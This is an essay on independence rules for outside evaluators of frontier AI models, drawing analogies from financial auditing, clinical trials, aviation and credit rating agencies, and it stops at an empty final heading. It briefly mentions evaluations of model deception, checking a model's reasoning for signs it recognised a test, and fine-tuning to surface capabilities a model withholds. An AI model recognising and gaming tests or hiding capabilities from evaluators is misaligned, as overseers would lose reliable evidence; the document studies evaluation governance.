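# Independence Rules from Financial Auditing, Clinical Trials and Aviation as Models for Third-Party AI Evaluation

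## How frontier AI models are evaluated by outsiders, and what independence means

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing or review of an AI model, or of the company that develops it, by an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer. It mostly concerns frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, and much of it happens in the last weeks before a release. By then, the developer's money, reputation and launch date are at stake. The developer also controls nearly everything the evaluator needs, from the model itself to its training records.

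Financial auditing, clinical research and aviation all have rules to stop an interested party from shaping the verdict on its own product. Auditors may not own shares in their clients. Doctors in many drug trials do not know which patients got the drug. The most critical flight software has to be checked by someone other than its author. People who design AI evaluations have started to borrow from all three fields, and how much they can usefully borrow depends on what outside evaluators do now.

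Developers also test their own models, with better access than anyone else has. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, contains the usual argument for bringing in outsiders as well. The agency accepted that internal evaluation was the more mature practice but thought it unlikely to be enough, because companies may judge themselves more leniently than an external evaluator would.

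### The tests and the testers

Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Propensity evaluations measure how likely it is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user. Red-teamers try to get round the model's safeguards. In a human uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others with only, for example, internet search, and researchers compare the results. These categories come from *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

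Results reach the public mainly through system cards, in which developers describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. It covers seven areas, including cyber capability, handling of harmful requests, and alignment, which is roughly whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Some results bear on risk thresholds that the company set for itself. For example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company's own staff ran most of the evaluations.

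*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026), a survey and proposal, estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI. METR, a non-profit with 21 to 50 staff, is known for testing how far models can work autonomously, especially on AI research. Apollo Research concentrates on deception and SecureBio on biological risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less of both. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 from the UK institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into.

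METR's work on Mythos 5.1 is an example of such an engagement. Anthropic reported that METR relied primarily on material from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. The model did markedly better than earlier Claude models on a constrained version of a contest in training a small language model quickly. It fell short of experts on the two tests that demanded the most judgement, one in open-ended research and the other in conceptual reasoning. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In a note above its own copy of the text, METR (2026) disclosed that the agreement was unpaid, and that METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final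 version.

Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. They noted that Google DeepMind frequently refers to third-party assessment without naming the assessors.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members are frontier developers, distinguished three functions of outside assessment. An assessor can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, probe the same safety claims with different methods, which the Forum calls robustness assessment, or provide expertise the internal team lacks. The Forum considered outsiders particularly valuable when a model is approaching or has reached a capability threshold, when the developer is introducing novel safeguards, and when testing requires highly specialised or classified knowledge. It stressed that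 outside assessors complement internal safety processes and do not replace them.

This list is sensible, but it lets the developer decide when to bring in outsiders. In the process the Frontier Model Forum describes, the internal team judges whether a model is nearing a threshold, so if an internal test misses a danger, the outsider who would have caught it may never be called in. Supplementation creates another problem, because an assessor who helped design a test is badly placed to review it later. The two reports also disagree about who counts as independent. The Forum allows that sufficiently separate internal assessors could do some robustness work, whereas Brundage and colleagues hold that an internal audit team cannot give credible assurance by itself.

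### Kinds of access

The access a developer grants limits what an evaluator can find. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses three terms from software testing and adds a fourth, "outside-the-box", for information about how a company built and deployed its model.

| Access | What the evaluator gets | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any inputs the evaluator sends | Send harmful requests and grade the replies |
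| Gray-box | Some internal information, such as written reasoning or the probabilities of possible next words | Read the reasoning for signs that the model recognised a test |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the values it computes as it works) | Calculate, from the model's internals, which inputs would defeat its safeguards |
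| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Check whether a test's questions were in the training data |

Researchers don't always use the same labels for the same kind of access. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning (training the model a little further) under white-box access, while Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box. Fine-tuning matters under either label because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still have the relevant knowledge, and fine-tuning can bring it out where ordinary questions fail.

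Black-box testing has another weakness that bears on independence. A developer who knows the questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw, as Casper and colleagues pointed out. Deeper access makes this harder to hide, but a copy of the model's valuable weights could leak. Casper and colleagues also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which evaluators may run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. The Frontier Model Forum would instead give assessors only the minimum information necessary.

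In practice, evaluators have had little more than black-box access. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and the few who saw models early rarely got them more than a few weeks before launch. The deepest arrangements that the team knew of added the model's written reasoning, some internal documents, versions with fewer safeguards and one staff interview. METR's arrangement for Mythos 5.1 was similar, combining gray-box access with outside-the-box information that Anthropic supplied. Even after agreeing to give access, companies can hinder an evaluation by tightly limiting how fast evaluators can send queries, or by updating the model partway through, which invalidates the earlier results.

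### Four senses of independence

Evaluators, companies and regulators often use "independent" to mean different things. Financial independence means that the evaluator's income does not depend on the developer or the verdict. This is hard for a small organisation to achieve, and many assessors are small, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* observes. Organisational independence means that evaluators do not answer to the people whose work they judge and do not need their permission to publish.

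Informational independence requires that the person who scores an answer not know facts that could bias the score, such as which model produced the answer or what result the developer needs. This conflicts with the demand for more access, because an evaluation team may need the developer's internal results to design a good test, while its graders would do better not to see them.

An evaluator is technically independent if it chooses its own methods and can carry them out. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, divide this into authority over a test's design and authority over the computers, data, funding and model access it needs. They studied twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but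 Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Evaluators who controlled the design but not those resources were at most partially independent. This result follows partly from the definition Adan and colleagues use, which requires the ability to run and repeat tests. The distinction is still useful for frontier models, because even a well-funded evaluator with excellent tests has to ask the developer for access to the model.

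An evaluator can have one kind of independence without the others. METR took no payment for its work on Mythos 5.1 and ran its own tests, but it depended on Anthropic for the model and most of the evidence, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

Financial dependence on a developer can weaken an evaluation even when nobody lies. In a hypothetical case, a six-person evaluator that earns most of its income from one developer agrees to test whether that developer's new model can break into company networks. It has prepared 30 short puzzles, each built around a single flaw, and ten long intrusions that look more like real attacks. The developer offers eight days of access and mentions that its own staff are already testing the long intrusions. The evaluator drops them, which removes the part of the test most likely to produce bad news.

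The model fully solves 14 of the 30 puzzles. In six more, it breaks into the machine but stops before copying the target file. The graders must decide whether those six count. The score is 67 per cent if they do and 47 per cent if they don't. The graders know that the developer will add safeguards if the score reaches 60 per cent, and that the launch is on Tuesday. There are decent arguments for both definitions of success, and the graders come to find the stricter one more persuasive, which puts the score below the threshold.

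Their draft mentions the six near misses and the missing intrusions. The developer, which has a contractual right to review the text, asks for a shorter version. The system card ends up with a single sentence stating that an external evaluator found the model below the threshold.

Replacing the fee with a charitable grant would not have fixed every problem, because the graders would still have known about the 60 per cent line. If that line had been hidden from them, they would still have scored only short puzzles. Even if the evaluator had been free to choose the tasks and had time to run them, the awkward paragraph could still have been cut in the final edit.

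Real arrangements allow all of these failures. Brundage and colleagues summed up the position in January 2026: "Evaluators depend on company goodwill." Developers take part voluntarily, apart from some legal duties such as those that come with signing the EU's code of practice, and they have considerable leverage over the terms. An evaluator who wants access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer, and so to soften embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues draw partly on their own experience. Several of them work at METR and Apollo Research, so they know first-hand about contracts that are mostly confidential, but they also have an interest in strengthening evaluators' position. Access has since deepened in at least one case. METR (2026) reported in November that its separate assessment of how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic drew on much more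 internal information than its pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.2.

### Three older fields

Independence rules in aviation are meant to catch design errors that the makers have overlooked. A regulator must approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, and the rules for critical software require that someone other than an item's author verify it. The emphasis is on organisational independence, sometimes only between two engineers in the same building. Brundage and colleagues read the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a regulator defers too much to a manufacturer's certification of its own work.

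Clinical trials protect patients against treatments that only seem to work. A doctor who hopes a drug will succeed may rate a borderline recovery generously without being dishonest, and a patient who knows he has taken it may feel better for that reason alone. Trial designers therefore care a great deal about informational independence. Where possible, they keep patients, doctors and assessors from learning who got which treatment. The graders with their six near misses were in much the same position as the hopeful doctor.

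Financial auditors examine a company's accounts so that investors and lenders do not have to rely on management's word. They look for misstatements caused by error or fraud, but the company they are auditing usually pays them. The profession's rules therefore focus on financial independence, and on the jobs and consulting contracts that can tie an auditor to a client. Brundage and colleagues thought this field offered perhaps the richest analogies for AI, including cautionary ones. They cited the Enron and Wirecard scandals as proof that auditors must be independent and disclose their conflicts of interest.

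## Limits on financial, employment and consulting ties

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen also advised on some of the off-balance-sheet partnerships that Enron used to hide debts and losses. A committee of Enron's board found in the Powers Report (2002) that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of these deals, LJM and Chewco. When the auditors reviewed how Enron had accounted for the partnerships, they were reviewing their own firm's advice. Auditors call this self-review, and it is awkward even for honest reviewers because they have to find fault with a colleague.

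Enron's fees gave Andersen another reason to avoid a dispute with its client. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron and decided to do so. Yearly fees might reach $100 million, according to an email summarising the meeting. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. It did not recover, even though the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

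Enron paid Andersen $52 million, less than 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of more than $8 billion. But the Houston office and David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, depended on Enron far more than the firm as a whole did. A test that compared Enron's fees with the whole firm's revenue would have missed this.

### What US law forbids

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which reinforced an older regulation, Rule 2-01 (17 CFR 210.2-01). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses this rule to decide whether an auditor is independent of a client. Under the rule's four guiding principles, the SEC considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has the auditor review its own work, has it act as the client's manager or employee, or makes it the client's advocate. The rule covers independence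 in appearance as well as in fact, so an auditor also fails if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially, even if the auditor believes it can.

The audit firm, the people on the audit, and their spouses and dependants may not own any shares in the client. The same ban applies to the audit team's superiors, the other partners in the lead partner's office, and any partner or manager who has done ten or more hours of non-audit work for the client. The firm may not accept a fee that depends on a particular result. It may buy the client's products as an ordinary customer, but it may not go into business with the client. An audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling the client other services, which partly addresses the Houston problem.

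Sarbanes-Oxley then bars auditors from selling their audit clients a list of services:

- bookkeeping
- design of financial information systems
- appraisals and valuations
- actuarial work
- outsourced internal audit
- management functions and human resources
- brokerage, investment advice and investment banking
- legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit

Other work, including most tax advice, is legal if the client's audit committee (the board members who supervise the audit) approves it in advance. An accounting firm may sell any of the banned services to companies it does not audit.

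The Act also limits familiarity between auditors and clients. The lead and reviewing partners must leave an audit after five consecutive years, and the SEC makes them stay away for another five. Other important partners on the audit may serve for seven years and must then take two off. An accounting firm may not audit a client whose chief executive, finance chief, controller or chief accounting officer worked for the firm on that client's audit in the year before the new audit began. This one-year cooling-off period is easy to wait out. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had left its auditor, Andersen, in 1991, a decade before Enron collapsed.

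The SEC imposes no waiting period on employees who move from an audit client to its accounting firm. But they may not take part in, or be in a position to influence, an audit of any period in which they worked for the client.

Most of these rules have a plausible counterpart in AI evaluation. An evaluator that built a developer's system for monitoring its AI agents would be like an auditor who had designed the client's accounting software. Running the developer's in-house tests under contract would resemble outsourced internal audit, and advising on whether to launch would be a management function. Auditors routinely point out flaws, and an evaluator could do the same during an evaluation, but it would compromise its independence if it designed the fix and then certified that it works.

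### Do consulting fees make audits worse?

Congress acted before researchers had settled whether selling other services to audit clients compromises auditors, and the question still isn't fully settled. US companies began to disclose what they paid their auditors for such services only in 2001. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) used those first disclosures and found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. These companies also reported larger discretionary accruals, the accounting adjustments that managers have the most freedom to choose. Both are common signs of manipulated earnings.

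Two other studies cast doubt on this finding. Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003), in *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, adjusted for differences in company performance and found no systematic evidence of the effect. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used a more direct measure: whether auditors of companies in financial distress warned that the company might not survive, which clients don't want them to do. Auditors with large consulting fees were no less likely to give the warning.

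Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) examined whether the U.S. government was right to ban auditors from selling certain other services to their audit clients. They compared the fees companies paid their auditors from 1995 to 2000 with whether the companies later had to correct their accounts. Fees for two of the banned services, financial system design and internal audit, had no significant link to corrections. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor, which Congress allowed, corrected their accounts less often. Only fees for a residual category of unspecified services were linked to more corrections. The tax result may arise because auditors who do other work for a client learn things that improve the audit.

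Two later findings support the bans. *Future Nonaudit Service Fees and Audit Quality* (Causholli, Chambers and Payne, 2014) found that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, audit quality was lower where the auditor went on to earn more consulting income from the client. *Disclosure of Fees Paid to Auditors and the Market Valuation of Earnings Surprises* (Francis and Ke, 2006) found that once auditors' fees became public, share prices responded less to earnings news from companies that paid their auditors a lot for other work, which suggests that investors trusted those audits less, whether or not they were right to.

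All of these studies are observational and rely on indirect signs of a bad audit, so they could easily miss a rare disaster like Enron. They don't support the claim that consulting fees usually corrupt auditors. The case for a ban rests more on how the fees look to outsiders, and on the few clients where the auditor's temptation is very large. The research on future fees may be the most relevant to AI, because a small evaluator with one contract has a strong incentive to win another.

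### Fee limits, with an example

Rule 2-01 sets no percentage limit on what an auditor may earn from one client, but EU Regulation 537/2014 sets two for auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. An auditor that has sold a client permitted non-audit services for three consecutive years may then charge no more for them than 70 per cent of that client's average audit fee over the previous three years. Enron's non-audit fees in 2000 were 108 per cent of its audit fee. The second limit concerns dependence on one client and applies once that client provides more than 15 per cent of the auditor's total fees. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), whose code many countries adopt or adapt, also uses 15 per cent for such clients. The UK Financial Reporting Council's Ethical Standard is stricter, at 10 per cent.

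Suppose an AI evaluator earns $4 million of its $20 million revenue from one developer. That 20 per cent share exceeds both thresholds, but the consequences of exceeding each are quite different.

| Rule | Trigger | What would happen to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | More than 15% in each of three consecutive years | It discusses the threat with the client's audit committee, which considers a review by another auditor. If the share stays above 15%, the committee may let it continue for at most two more years |
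| IESBA Code | More than 15% in two consecutive years | It must consider having an outside accountant review the work before it issues its opinion. After five such years it must normally resign |
| UK Ethical Standard | Fees expected to exceed 10% regularly | It may not do the audit |

To get down to 15 per cent while keeping the $4 million, the evaluator would need total revenue of about $26.7 million, or about $6.7 million more from other sources. To reach 10 per cent, it would have to double its revenue to $40 million. If its other income stayed at $16 million, it could charge the developer up to about $2.8 million under the 15 per cent limit and about $1.8 million under the 10 per cent limit.

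A developer's share also depends on what is counted. Developers sometimes give evaluators free use of their models as credits. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as the evaluator's own resources, but treat these credits as only partly under its control because the provider can withdraw them. If the developer in the example also supplied credits worth $1 million, its true share would be $5 million of $21 million, or nearly 24 per cent.

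These thresholds would be hard to meet in a field with so few customers. An evaluator whose only income was equal fees from six developers would earn 16.7 per cent from each, exceeding the 15 per cent limit with all of them. It would need seven equal clients to meet that limit, and ten to satisfy the UK rule. Small specialists would have to find grants, government contracts or work in other industries, whereas a big consulting firm would pass easily. The EU and IESBA grace periods are also too long for AI, because a developer may release a dozen models before an auditor reaches its fifth year.

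In January 2025 the IESBA extended independence rules modelled on those for audits to people who aren't accountants. The rules are part of its ethics standards for anyone who checks companies' sustainability reports, and the standards apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

### The evaluators' own standard

AI evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum published in December 2025. The forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations that, according to the launch notice for Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, work in the public interest. Transluce is a non-profit research lab in San Francisco. In Adan and colleagues' summary of the standard's provisions on working conditions, a credible evaluator needs at least the freedom to send the model any queries, enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, enough time,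 and control over scope, methods and how results are presented. Four further provisions deal with conflicts of interest.

An evaluator's payment must not depend on its results. A developer can pay $500,000 for a finished evaluation, for example, but cannot make the payment conditional on the model staying below a danger threshold. The SEC's ban on contingent fees for auditors is similar. Neither rule stops an evaluator from worrying that it will lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

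AEF-1 requires anyone with direct equity in the developer to step aside from the evaluation, but their organisation can carry on. This is milder than Rule 2-01, under which one team member's shares can make the whole firm lose its independence. AEF-1's equity rule also leaves a gap because it covers only direct holdings. Google and Amazon own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns one in OpenAI, so an evaluator with ordinary technology shares may have a small indirect interest in the outcome.

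Evaluators must disclose their conflicts of interest. Readers who know about a tie can discount the findings, though it is hard to say by how much. Disclosure takes little effort, so it is a reasonable minimum for a field where bans are not yet practical.

The evaluator must also keep editorial control of its report. METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could edit, is a borderline case. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more precise arrangement for evaluators who work inside a developer. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would make sure that the developer removed nothing merely because it was unfavourable, and would tell readers when a redaction affected the conclusions.

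*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues) goes further than AEF-1 on some points. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, covering both equity and the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one developer. It also recommends standard contract terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, the first-named author of AEF-1, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so neither document is an independent endorsement of the other.

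Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles, but US accounting law has no waiting period for people who leave a client to join its auditor. An evaluator hoping for a job at the developer may go easy on it. Someone who has just left the developer may be asked to judge systems they helped build or to criticise former colleagues.

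Charnock and colleagues list contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's secrets from an evaluator who has seen the company from the inside. The same clause could also protect the evaluation, but its details would differ, because protecting secrets means keeping the evaluator away from rival developers for a while, while protecting the evaluation means keeping them off the payroll of the developer under review.

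### The shortage of qualified people

Strict rules on equity and employment could leave almost nobody qualified to evaluate frontier models. The field is small, and many of the people who understand these models best learned about them at a developer and were paid partly in shares. Miles Brundage, for example, worked at OpenAI until 2024. An accountant who joins an audit can sell prohibited shares the same day, but an employee of a private AI company may have to wait for the company to permit a sale, and a forced sale could cost them a lot of money. Requiring evaluators to spend two years away from the industry would also do more harm than it does in accounting, because knowledge of how to test frontier models goes out of date quickly.

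One answer is to let such people serve in limited roles. A former engineer who still holds OpenAI shares could explain how training runs work, suggest where a model might hide a capability, or write test tasks for a different company's model. Somebody without a stake would choose the final tasks, score the answers and sign the report. The SEC similarly keeps a client's former employees off particular audits without expelling them from the profession. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise, and either would make it easier to reassign people.

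I would expect this to work well in an organisation of 200 and badly in one of six.

In a small team, the shareholder is often the most senior technical person, and colleagues will defer to that person's view of a borderline result even if the rules bar them from voting. Someone also has to enforce the limits on roles, and disclosure helps because outsiders can compare each person's interests with the work they did.

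### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic chose the opposite kind of evaluator, a very large firm with commercial entanglements. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that staff from Accenture, a global consulting firm, would work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. They would red-team models, assess alignment and test safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such work. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although the company said that pooled or government money would be better.

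Four weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The post named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

Accenture would easily pass a firm-wide fee test. Even on the extreme assumption that Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in fees, that would be $200 million a year, or roughly 0.3 per cent of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. But the evaluation work belongs to Faculty, a specialist AI business that Accenture bought in 2026 and that had more than 400 professionals, according to AI Spectrum India. For a unit of that size, $200 million a year would be about half a million dollars per person. Faculty could depend heavily on Anthropic even though the fees would be a tiny share of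 Accenture's revenue, much as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron.

The business ties are a more serious problem. In December 2025 Anthropic said that it and Accenture would jointly invest in a Claude "Center of Excellence" inside Accenture and design new products there. According to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025), Accenture planned to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude. On its website, Accenture offers clients a "ready-made bench of Claude experts" and advertises Cyber.AI, a security platform it launched with Anthropic. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

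Rule 2-01 would allow Accenture to buy Claude Code as an ordinary customer, but it would not allow an auditor to develop and market products with the company it audits. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe for corporate networks, they would damage one of their employer's product lines. AEF-1's provisions on equity and results-based pay would not cover this conflict, because Accenture's interest lies in selling services built on the model. The disclosure provision would cover it, and most of the relevant facts are public. It is doubtful that Accenture meets Anthropic's own test of operational independence, because so much of its work now runs on Anthropic's software.

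Separating Faculty from the rest of Accenture might help, but the companies' descriptions of the acquisition suggest that they plan to integrate. Accenture (2026) said that Faculty's people and products would help clients "safely apply and scale AI". AI Spectrum India reported that Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, would also become Accenture's chief technology officer. The head of the evaluating unit would then also help run the business that sells Claude. Faculty may also face a self-review problem, because it was doing safety work for Anthropic and OpenAI before the acquisition. If that work was only testing, it creates no conflict, but if Faculty helped design any safeguards, its staff should not now assess them.

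Anthropic has some good arguments for working with Accenture. Few organisations could supply hundreds of evaluators quickly, and Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with OpenAI, announced a few days before the one with Anthropic. Having both partnerships makes it less reliant on either company but gives it a stake in how the two rivals compare. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is more critical, citing the Anthropic deal in a warning that evaluation on developers' terms is becoming normal before anyone has built the institutions to keep evaluators honest.

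By October, Anthropic had also begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. METR, a non-profit that sells no Claude-based products, can therefore look at some of the same systems as Accenture. If the two reach different conclusions, outsiders will have some basis for judging whether Accenture's business ties affected its work.

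## Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the auditee-pays model, the organisation under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Anthropic chose both Accenture and METR, and it is paying for Accenture's work. Limits on shareholdings and consulting do not change that arrangement.

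### How a fixed fee can still create pressure

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 regardless of what the report says, as AEF-1 requires, and the evaluator hopes to win the same contract for the next model. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance after a mild report and a 60 per cent chance after a harsh one, a harsh report lowers its expected income by $150,000, even if nobody at the developer mentions the next contract. The loss is larger if losing one contract means losing all the later ones.

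Developers can also shop around for an evaluator, which distorts verdicts even if every evaluator is honest. Three evaluators might estimate that a model succeeds at a certain cyberattack 45, 55 and 65 per cent of the time because they use different tests. A developer that learns all three estimates before signing a contract will be tempted to hire the evaluator with the lowest. Over time, the other two will notice this and have a reason to choose tests that produce lower estimates.

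An evaluator that takes no fee does not depend on the developer for income, but it still needs access to the developer's next model. An accountant who loses a client can find another company to audit, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that falls out with one cannot replace the access it loses. Brundage and colleagues point out that other auditing fields partly offset such pressures with compulsory audits, standard contract terms and regulators. Where evaluation is voluntary, the developer can also decline to hire any evaluator.

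### Credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After 1974, S&P's ratings rose until the gap disappeared. The rise averaged about a fifth of a rating category and occurred only among bonds whose issuers had more to gain from a good rating or probably paid higher fees.

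Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies that charged issuers came to predict default more accurately and sooner, relative to agencies that investors paid. On that reading, the new ratings were more optimistic because they were better informed.

What happened in the 2000s is much harder to defend. Banks packaged home loans into complex securities and needed top ratings to sell them. A bank that could not get a triple-A rating from one agency would go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. The three largest agencies doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations attributed most of the increase to complex products. In 2006 Moody's gave triple-A ratings to $869 billion of mortgage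 securities, of which 83 per cent were later downgraded, according to public hearing figures in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. The Senate investigators also concluded that Moody's and S&P knew in 2006 that risky mortgages were going bad but kept issuing good ratings for another six months, as HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis* reported.

The agencies blamed the complexity of the securities. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) tested that excuse on a simpler product, corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a $2.25 billion credit line that Disney took out in 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. If agencies considered only the borrower's financial health, this difference should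 not affect their ratings.

Herpfer and Maturana found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the cost of a downgrade made a downgrade about 26 per cent less likely in any given quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. The study followed the same agency and client over time, so shopping for a lenient agency cannot explain the result. The pattern held from 2001 to 2016, even after the financial crisis and the legal settlements in which both agencies promised to do better.

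Adding competitors may not help either. Herpfer and Maturana cite research by Becker and Milbourn, who found that the quality of S&P's and Moody's corporate ratings fell as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Similarly, having more AI evaluators may not make them more independent as long as developers choose among them, because each new evaluator gives developers another option when looking for a lenient one.

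Reformers have tried to change how credit rating agencies are chosen and paid. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge banks up front for their ratings, so that they would earn something even if the bank chose a competitor. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to complex securities, but the final Dodd-Frank Act replaced this with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan. Insurance Journal (2011) observed that the law did little to change who pays.

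Having investors pay for ratings again would create a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that ratings favour the paying investors' existing positions, although the bias is weaker when the rated company's own investors are sophisticated.

### Audit committees and rotation

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay for their own audits, but managers no longer choose the auditor. In a listed US company, the audit committee appoints the auditor and sets the fee. Its members must be directors who accept no pay from the company beyond their directors' fees. Enron also had an audit committee, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school, so having one does not guarantee an independent audit. In *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright, 2010), some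 of the auditors interviewed said that managers still had a lot of influence over which auditors were hired and fired.

An AI developer's independent directors could hire its evaluators in the same way, but the directors would have weaker reasons to be strict. Directors answer to shareholders, who lose money when a company's accounts are false. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no shares in the company.

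The European Union also limits how long a client can keep its auditor. Under Regulation 537/2014, a listed company, bank or insurer must normally change audit firms after ten years. Member states may extend this to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm then cannot audit the same client for four years. The United States requires individual partners to rotate but lets the firm stay indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of rotating firms before Sarbanes-Oxley was passed, but that Congress did not adopt the idea.

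Supporters of mandatory rotation argue that an audit firm with a fixed leaving date has less future income from the client to lose and knows that a successor will look at its work. Opponents reply that an auditor understands a client least in its first years. Carcello and Nagy's *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (2004) found that fraud in US companies was more common during an audit firm's first three years and no more common after a long relationship. But most of those companies had changed auditors voluntarily, and a company with something to hide may be more likely to switch.

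Italy offers a better test because it has required rotation since the 1970s. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that Italian auditors became more conservative in the last three-year term before they had to leave, as supporters of rotation would predict. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran, Francis and colleagues, 2015) found evidence that supports opponents. New auditors worked about 17 per cent more hours than normal for fees about 16 per cent lower, yet the quality of reported earnings was worse in their first three years than later.

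Both effects are probably real. Rotation weakens the hope of repeat business mainly near the end of an auditor's term, and a new auditor starts with less knowledge of the client. The client still chooses the successor.

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, writing in Tech Policy Press, recommend rotating AI assessors after a set period as well. Rotation would be difficult because there are so few specialists. If SecureBio had to stop testing a developer's models, Apollo Research could not simply take over, because the two specialise in different risks.

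### The Gujarat experiment

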